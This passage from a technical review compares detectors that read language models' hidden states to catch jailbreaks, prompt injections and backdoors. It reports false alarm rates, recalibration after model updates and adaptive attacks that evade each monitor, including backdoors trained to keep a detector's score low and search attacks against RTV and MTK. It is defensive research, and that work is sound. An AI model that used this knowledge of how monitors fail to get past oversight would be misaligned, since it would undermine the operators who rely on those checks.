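False alarm rates varied just as much. At one fixed threshold, the Llama probes wrongly flagged 0.4% of the instructions in Dolly and 17.4% of the emails in Enron. An operator using the same threshold could therefore see a false alarm rate below the 1% row of the first table or above the 15% row, depending on the traffic.

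A simpler detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measured how close a prompt was to typical malicious and harmless ones, flagged 7.3% of the Enron emails. But it caught only 34% of the injections from the LLMail-Inject contest, compared with 71% for the probe. These results all come from single layers. In Geometry-Lite's transfer tests, combining layers reduced the performance loss on an unseen benchmark but didn't eliminate it.

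### What have the probes learned?

Poor transfer would make sense if probes learned the typical wording of harmful prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this by replacing the harmful part of each request while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes in three models flagged 63–92% of these harmless requests, but at most 17% after GPT-4o rephrased them. A classifier that counted words and short phrases was also nearly as accurate as the probes on familiar data.

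Wang and colleagues trained each of these probes on one harmful dataset and one harmless one. The datasets differ in style as well as in harm, so a probe could separate them without learning to recognize harm. The results reflect this narrow training and don't show that the hidden states lack information about harm.

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested probes on pairs of requests about the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate, such as a request for help deploying malware and another for help analysing it after an attack. Language models drafted the pairs from Schwarz's criteria, and Schwarz reviewed them by hand. The probes had been trained on ordinary harmful and harmless datasets and had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on similar data. On 70 of the pairs, with their thresholds unchanged, they caught 94–100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69–99% of the legitimate ones.

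The harmful request still scored higher than its partner in 83–93% of pairs. The probes had learned something relevant, but scores varied so much between topics that no single threshold worked well. Even after Schwarz chose new thresholds using other matched pairs, the average of the two error rates was 23–33%. New probes trained on matched pairs did distinguish harmful requests from their partners in the three models tested.

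*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of probe, meant to detect whether a prompt comes from an evaluation or from real use. A standard probe mistook more than 94% of real-use prompts in benchmark format for evaluations. A probe trained on data in which format and context varied independently learned to distinguish evaluations from real use.

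Matched training data is therefore a promising remedy for probes trained on labeled examples, but a detector like LCF has no harmful examples to match. Its operator can still add harmless questions about malware to the calibration set, though this might make real attacks on the same subject look more normal.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, propose an improvement that takes less compute. They add a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign, and read the hidden state at the end of that instruction. The software then discards the instruction, so the answer the user receives doesn't change. On datasets left out of training, the method raised the average AUROC by 3.8 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 in Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 in Qwen3.5-9B.

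Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well. The benefit seems to come mostly from making the model classify something. David and Fomin don't claim that the improved probe measures true harmfulness.

### Recalibration and computing cost

A detector can also become outdated when its model changes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models but not the probes. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43–54%, depending on the method. Realigning the new hidden states with the old ones repaired all 111 of the damaged probes on which Duan tried it, without any new labels.

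An update can change the number of alarms even if it leaves the AUROC unchanged. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking of the inputs stays the same but more of them exceed the threshold, so it makes sense to reset the threshold after every update. For LCF, this means running the 200 ordinary examples through the new model and recalculating the averages, which takes little computation.

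Changes in traffic are harder to notice because nobody announces them. But when attacks are rare, nearly all alarms are false, so the share of traffic flagged is a good estimate of the false-positive rate. In the first table's 1% row, the detector flags 1.09% of all prompts. If that share suddenly tripled, the operator could inspect a sample of the flagged prompts to see whether an attack or a new group of customers caused the increase.

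A detector that uses only the last token needs little storage, even if it reads every layer. For Llama-3-8B, it would store 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers, or about 256 kilobytes at 16-bit precision. Storing every token takes more space. Gao found that the values from one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, took up 4 to 41 megabytes, depending on the length of the text. Capturing that one layer added no measurable delay for single prompts.

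### What to do with a flagged input

An operator who blocked every flagged prompt, as LCF does, would refuse about one in seven ordinary prompts at a false-positive rate of 15%, which is too many for most products.

Sending flagged prompts to a second model is more practical. In the first row of the table, this model would check about 15,000 of the 100,000 prompts. Suppose it clears 99% of the harmless ones and keeps 95% of the malicious ones. That leaves about 150 false alarms and 90 correct ones, so 38% of alarms are correct. If the second model tends to misjudge the same prompts as the detector and clears only 90% of the harmless ones, the share falls to 6%. The second check should therefore use different evidence, such as the text of the prompt or the start of the answer.

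*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system of this kind built by Anthropic. A linear probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, and the final score combines the two. The system refused 0.05% of queries in real traffic, and its computing overhead was 3.5% of the previous generation's. An earlier version without the probe, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

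Some of the refused queries were presumably harmful, so the newer system's false-positive rate should be no higher than about 0.05%, far below the rates reported for LCF. But the classifiers were trained on examples of the content they were meant to block, so their success doesn't show that a detector of unusual layer profiles could achieve a similarly low rate.

People can review only a small number of alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector would raise about 1,100 alarms per 100,000 prompts, which would take 36 hours to review at two minutes each. The 240 alarms left after the second model filters them would take eight hours. Human review is also too slow for a chat, though a payment or a database change can often wait.

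An operator can respond to a flagged input by restricting what an agent does next instead of stopping the task. For example, an email assistant could still summarise a flagged message but need the user's confirmation before sending anything, so a false alarm would add one click for the user.

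## Does the signal survive inputs designed to avoid detection?

Almost every detection rate so far comes from attacks written without the detector in mind. An attacker who knows an operator monitors hidden states can look for an input that misleads the model without triggering the monitor. According to *Learning to Verify* (2026), a paper on classifiers, a detector can seem effective against fixed attacks but fail once attackers target its score.

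### What does the attacker know?

The results depend heavily on the attacker's knowledge.

- An unaware attacker doesn't know that a detector exists. They may rewrite a prompt each time the model refuses, but nothing they do depends on the detector.
- A verdict-only attacker can submit inputs and see which ones the detector flags. LCF shows a fixed message whenever it withholds an answer, so every user of a system protected by LCF would be in this position. A monitor that silently logs its alarms gives nothing away.
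- A full-knowledge attacker has the model's weights and the detector's formulas, calibration statistics and threshold, and can run both privately.

Evading the detector is useless if the attack itself fails. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, therefore combine the two:

$$\text{evasion rate}=A\times(1-T)$$

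Here $A$ is the share of attempts that make the model comply, and $T$ is the true-positive rate. If 72% of attempts succeed and the detector catches 76%, the evasion rate is 17%, assuming the detector catches successful attempts as often as failed ones. If successful attempts tend to look the most ordinary, the true rate is higher.

### Why might many layers be harder to fool than one?

To evade a detector that reads one layer, an attacker only has to make that layer look normal. Min and colleagues argue that suppressing the signal at every layer at once is fundamentally harder. Each layer also transforms what it receives, so a change that hides the signal at layer 18 may not hide it at layer 32.

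This argument has a limit, which is clearest in LCF. LCF's score for a layer is only the length of a scaled deviation, and many different deviations have the same length. In two dimensions, for example, scaled deviations of (3, 4) and (5, 0) point in different directions but both score 5. Across Llama-3-8B, 32 scores constrain 131,072 numbers, so many unusual displacements can still have ordinary scores.

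An attacker can't produce every pattern of representations that would avoid detection. Someone who only writes a prompt chooses its tokens, but the model's weights determine the representations those tokens produce. Training a backdoor gives an attacker far more freedom because it also gives them control over the weights.

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) reports that several leading kinds of detector that read hidden states were vulnerable to evasion, although evasion made the model perform worse on a complex coding task. Measuring more numbers doesn't solve this problem, since detectors that apply Mahalanobis distance to full hidden states already use thousands of dimensions.

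A detector is robust to evasion only if any input that causes the behaviour also gets flagged. This is the case when the model complies only if some signal is low and the detector flags inputs for which that signal is low. If compliance doesn't depend on what the detector measures, an attacker can return the measurement to normal and still get the model to comply.

### LCF against backdoor trainers

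Min and colleagues tested LCF against a full-knowledge attacker who trains a backdoor to keep LCF's score low. They used Llama-3-8B, one hidden behaviour (the insult) and three triggers, and varied how much weight the attacker put on evasion. Each entry gives the share of triggered prompts that got past LCF, then the share that got past the version that reads only the third-from-last layer:

| Weight on evasion | Single word | Date phrase | Instruction-style prefix |
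|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 1 | 0% / 27.5% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 2 | 15.5% / 97% | 2% / 98.5% | 0% / 35% |
| 5 | 16.5% / 90% | 4% / 97% | 76.5% / 100% |

LCF remained fully effective under mild pressure. At a weight of 2, reading every layer made a large difference, as the single-layer version missed nearly all the prompts with two of the triggers. At a weight of 5, however, LCF missed 76.5% of the prompts with the instruction-style prefix.

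The evasion rates for the other two triggers barely rose between weights of 2 and 5. Min and colleagues suggest that raising the weight further would make the backdoor unreliable. That trade-off would limit evasion, but they don't report how often the backdoors still worked at each weight. The plateau is also weak evidence of a limit, because the prefix backdoor showed no evasion up to a weight of 2 before jumping to 76.5%.

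It's also unclear why a backdoor should have to cause unusual displacements, given how much Lasnier and colleagues' language-switching triggers rely on ordinary components.

Min and colleagues don't report how much computing time evasion took, but a backdoor trainer does that computation only once, before releasing the model, and can then use the trigger as often as they like. The experiment covers one model and doesn't test jailbreaks or prompt injections written to evade LCF, which Min and colleagues leave to future work.

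### A fingerprint based on refusal

Derya and Sunar designed Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) around a signal that a jailbreak has to affect. The detector, which they present in *Revisiting JBShield*, works on Llama-3-8B as follows:

1. Use 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to find a refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32.
2. For a new prompt, take the hidden states of the last five tokens at each of these layers, and measure their cosine similarity to that layer's refusal direction. This gives 15 numbers, the prompt's fingerprint.
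3. Calculate the fingerprint's Mahalanobis distance from the average harmless fingerprint and from the average harmful one.
4. Take the smaller distance, and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

The score is

$$M(x)=\min\big(d_{\text{harmless}}(x),\,d_{\text{harmful}}(x)\big)$$

RTV scores a prompt by its distance to the nearer of two groups, so a prompt with distances of 8 and 3 scores 3, and one with distances of 7 and 9 scores 7. It flags prompts that resemble neither group. A plain harmful request resembles one of them, so RTV lets it through and relies on the model to refuse it.

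Derya and Sunar tested RTV on 164 jailbreaks they had written to fool an earlier detector, JBShield. RTV had an AUROC of 0.99. It caught all 164 at a 5% false-positive rate and 81% of them at a 1% rate. They also tested it on 50 prompts from each of nine standard jailbreak methods. RTV caught every prompt from five methods, but only 88% of GCG prompts, 72% of AutoDAN prompts and 58% of PAIR prompts.

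A full-knowledge attacker got past RTV and obtained a harmful answer for 7% of requests, compared with 53.4% for the attack on JBShield. Derya and Sunar measure computation in search steps, and the attack on RTV took 515 on average, 13 times the 40 for JBShield. Much of the extra computation went into failed attempts, since the successful ones took 181 steps on average.

Derya and Sunar argue that the attacker has to suppress refusal while keeping the fingerprint of a harmless prompt, and that these aims conflict. They attribute this result to that conflict rather than to the number of measurements.

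Their own measurements make the conflict less obvious. At layer 18, the cosines are positive for harmless prompts, negative for harmful ones and close to zero for the jailbreaks. So when a harmful request starts to look acceptable to the model, its cosine appears to move towards the harmless values, as an attacker needs it to do to avoid detection. Matching those values fully may be harder. By layer 32, the jailbreaks' values shift back towards those of harmful prompts, perhaps because the model still has to represent the request to answer it.

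There are other reasons to be cautious about the 7%. Derya and Sunar's formula for the adaptive attack doesn't match their description of it. If the experiment followed the formula, the attacker was weaker than they intended. The attack also used only one style of search, which may not be the best option against RTV. PAIR isn't designed to avoid RTV, yet 42% of its prompts went undetected. It's unclear how many of those would have obtained a harmful answer.

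### Ranking a prompt's neighbours

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), the detector that Zhang and colleagues propose, compares a prompt with known prompts at every layer:

1. Run 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts through the model, and store the last token's hidden state at each layer.
2. For a new prompt, rank all 1,600 reference prompts at each layer by their distance from it.
3. Find the ten nearest harmless prompts and average their ranks.
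4. Pass the resulting layer profile to an isolation forest fitted to the profiles of harmless prompts.

If the ten nearest prompts at some layer are all harmless, their ranks are 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If 30 harmful prompts are closer than any harmless one, the average rank of the ten nearest harmless prompts is at least 35.5.

Zhang and colleagues report that harmless prompts stay among other harmless prompts throughout the model. Jailbreaks tend to lie closer to harmful prompts around layers 16 to 20, then move towards harmless ones after about layer 22. Despite its name, MTK records a relative position at each layer rather than measuring this movement directly. An isolation forest doesn't use the order of its inputs, so rearranging the layers in the same way for every prompt wouldn't systematically change the scores.

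MTK's average AUROC across ten jailbreak methods was between 0.92 and 0.95 in each of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It detected 93% of GCG prompts at a 5% false-positive rate, 74% at 1% and only 19% at 0.1%. It wrongly flagged 2% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, although 200 of its harmless reference prompts came from the same benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of each detector. Four earlier detectors caught between 0% and 28% of the adapted prompts in Llama-2-7B, and none in Vicuna-7B. MTK caught 76% and 85%:

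| Detector | Evasion rate, Llama-2-7B | Evasion rate, Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier detectors, average | 60% | 88% |
| MTK | 17% | 13% |

The comparison may favour MTK because the attacks on it were less direct. An attacker can calculate which small changes would lower an ordinary detector's score, but MTK uses rankings, which small changes usually leave unchanged. The attacks on MTK therefore targeted three simpler quantities that should move with the ranks. *Learning to Verify* cautions that attacks unable to optimise through a defence can make it look more robust than it is.

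The detailed results for Llama-2-7B suggest that the attacks partly failed to work as intended. Detection should fall as the attacker puts more weight on evasion. With one stand-in, it instead rose from 75% to 100%, and the model almost stopped complying. With another, it varied between 71% and 95% without a clear trend. Zhang and colleagues' average evasion rate of 7% includes these failures. The highest rate, 19%, is more informative because a real attacker would keep the best version.

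The remaining stand-in gives the best evidence that evasion has a cost:

| Weight on evasion | Model complied | Detector caught | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62% | 80% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 52% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 21% | 29% | 15% |

At the highest weights, MTK classified far more prompts as ordinary, but far fewer worked as jailbreaks, so the evasion rate hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks might break their assumption that jailbreaks follow a distinctive path. They didn't test an attacker who learns by trial and error from MTK's classifications and so doesn't need a stand-in.

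A similar doubt applies to the defence tested in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026), which acts on hidden states at several layers of a model that reads both images and text. Without the defence, attacks succeeded 79% of the time. With it, attacks designed without knowledge of the defence succeeded 12% of the time, and attacks designed with full knowledge of it succeeded 6–14% of the time. Full knowledge barely helped, which could mean that the defence is strong or that the attack was poorly optimised. The test used only 100 examples, too few to tell such similar rates apart.

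### Keeping part of the monitor secret

A full-knowledge attacker can rehearse against an exact copy of the detector. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, try to prevent this with a secret key. Most detectors look for a signal that forms in the model naturally, but activation watermarking trains one into it:

1. Use the key to draw a random direction for each monitored layer.
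2. Fine-tune the model so that its hidden states align with these directions when it writes harmful content and with the opposite directions when it writes harmless content. A penalty keeps its answers close to those of the original model.
3. While the model answers a user, measure how closely each token's hidden states align with the secret directions.
4. Average the results over the response, and raise an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

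The score is

$$T=\frac{\sum_t w_t c_t}{\sum_t w_t},\qquad c_t=\sum_\ell\cos\big(h_{\ell,t},\,k_\ell\big)$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$ and $k_\ell$ is that layer's secret direction. The weight $w_t$ rises through the response, because harmful content tends to become more explicit as an answer goes on.

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of only about 0.016, so an attacker who draws another key learns almost nothing about the operator's. High dimensionality therefore helps the operator hide the monitor, even though it helps attackers evade ordinary detectors.

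The main test used Qwen2.5-7B and prompts from AutoDAN. The adaptive attacker knew everything except the key and rehearsed against substitute monitors. These are the shares of harmful responses that each monitor missed at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Monitor | Unaware attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |
| Probe on hidden states, no key | 75% | 93% |
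| Activation watermarking | 68% | 37% |

These figures count only responses that were harmful, whereas RTV's 7% counts all attempts, so the two aren't comparable.

Adapting the attack helped against the ordinary probe but not against the watermark. Aremu and colleagues explain that evading one random key doesn't reliably help an attacker evade another. That would explain why adapting brings no benefit, but not why it leaves the attacker worse off. An attacker could choose not to adapt, so 68% is the safer estimate of AutoDAN's evasion rate. Across the four kinds of attack they tested, unaware attackers evaded the watermark 34–68% of the time.

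Testing prompts against four keys at once didn't clearly help the attacker either. Of 1,000 candidate prompts, 16 produced harmful answers that escaped all four monitors, and 6 of those 16 also escaped a fifth monitor with a new key. With only 16 cases, the true rate of escape from the fifth monitor could be anywhere from 18% to 61%. The attacker needed about 167 candidates for each one that escaped all five monitors.

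The watermark lowered the model's scores by at most 2.2 percentage points on seven benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics, coding and other skills. Only an operator who can fine-tune the model can add it. Aremu and colleagues also assume that attackers never see the monitor's verdicts. This is reasonable if the operator logs alarms for later review, but blocking a flagged answer would reveal the verdict to the attacker.

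### Who has tried to break these defences?

The table shows which attackers each defence has faced.

| Attacker | LCF | RTV | MTK | Activation watermarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the detector | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Sees only verdicts | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Knows everything except a key | No key | No key | No key | Tested |
| Knows everything | Backdoors only | One style of search | Stand-ins only | Not tested |

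Only the people who built the four detectors appear to have run adaptive tests on them, and developers' own tests can miss attacks that work. JBShield's developers reported that no adapted GCG attack succeeded on Llama-3-8B, but Derya and Sunar reached a success rate of 53.4%, and 64.1% when they recalibrated JBShield with a different number of examples. Derya and Sunar weren't neutral testers, however. Like Zhang and colleagues, they broke earlier detectors in a paper that proposes a new one, which they had less reason to attack as hard.

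Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which doesn't rely on layer profiles, has faced much broader testing. Participants in a bounty programme spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and none found one method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

Evading the previous generation of these classifiers could make the model's answers less accurate. One attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%. The answers an attacker obtained this way would probably be less reliable too, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that others could reduce accuracy less.

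Even a large bounty programme can miss a weakness. Participants in this one found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the system either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.
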